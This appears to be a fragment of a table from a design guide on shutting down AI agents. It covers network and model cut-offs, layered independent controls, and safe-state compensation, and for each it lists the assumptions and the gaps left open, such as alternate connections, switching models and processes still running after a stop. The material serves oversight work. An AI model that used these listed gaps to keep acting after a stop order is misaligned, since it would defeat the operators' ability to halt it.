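| Network cut-off | Agents that ignore or never receive an order | The agents have no other connection | Work that outside services have already accepted |
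| Model cut-off | Agents that keep deciding on new actions | The agents can't switch to another model | Running tools, queues and timers |
| Several independent layers | The failure of any one control | The controls don't share a server, account or blind spot | Faults that nobody knew they shared |
| Safe states and compensation | Work left half done by an abrupt stop | A separate, limited permission for closing actions | Effects that nobody can offset |
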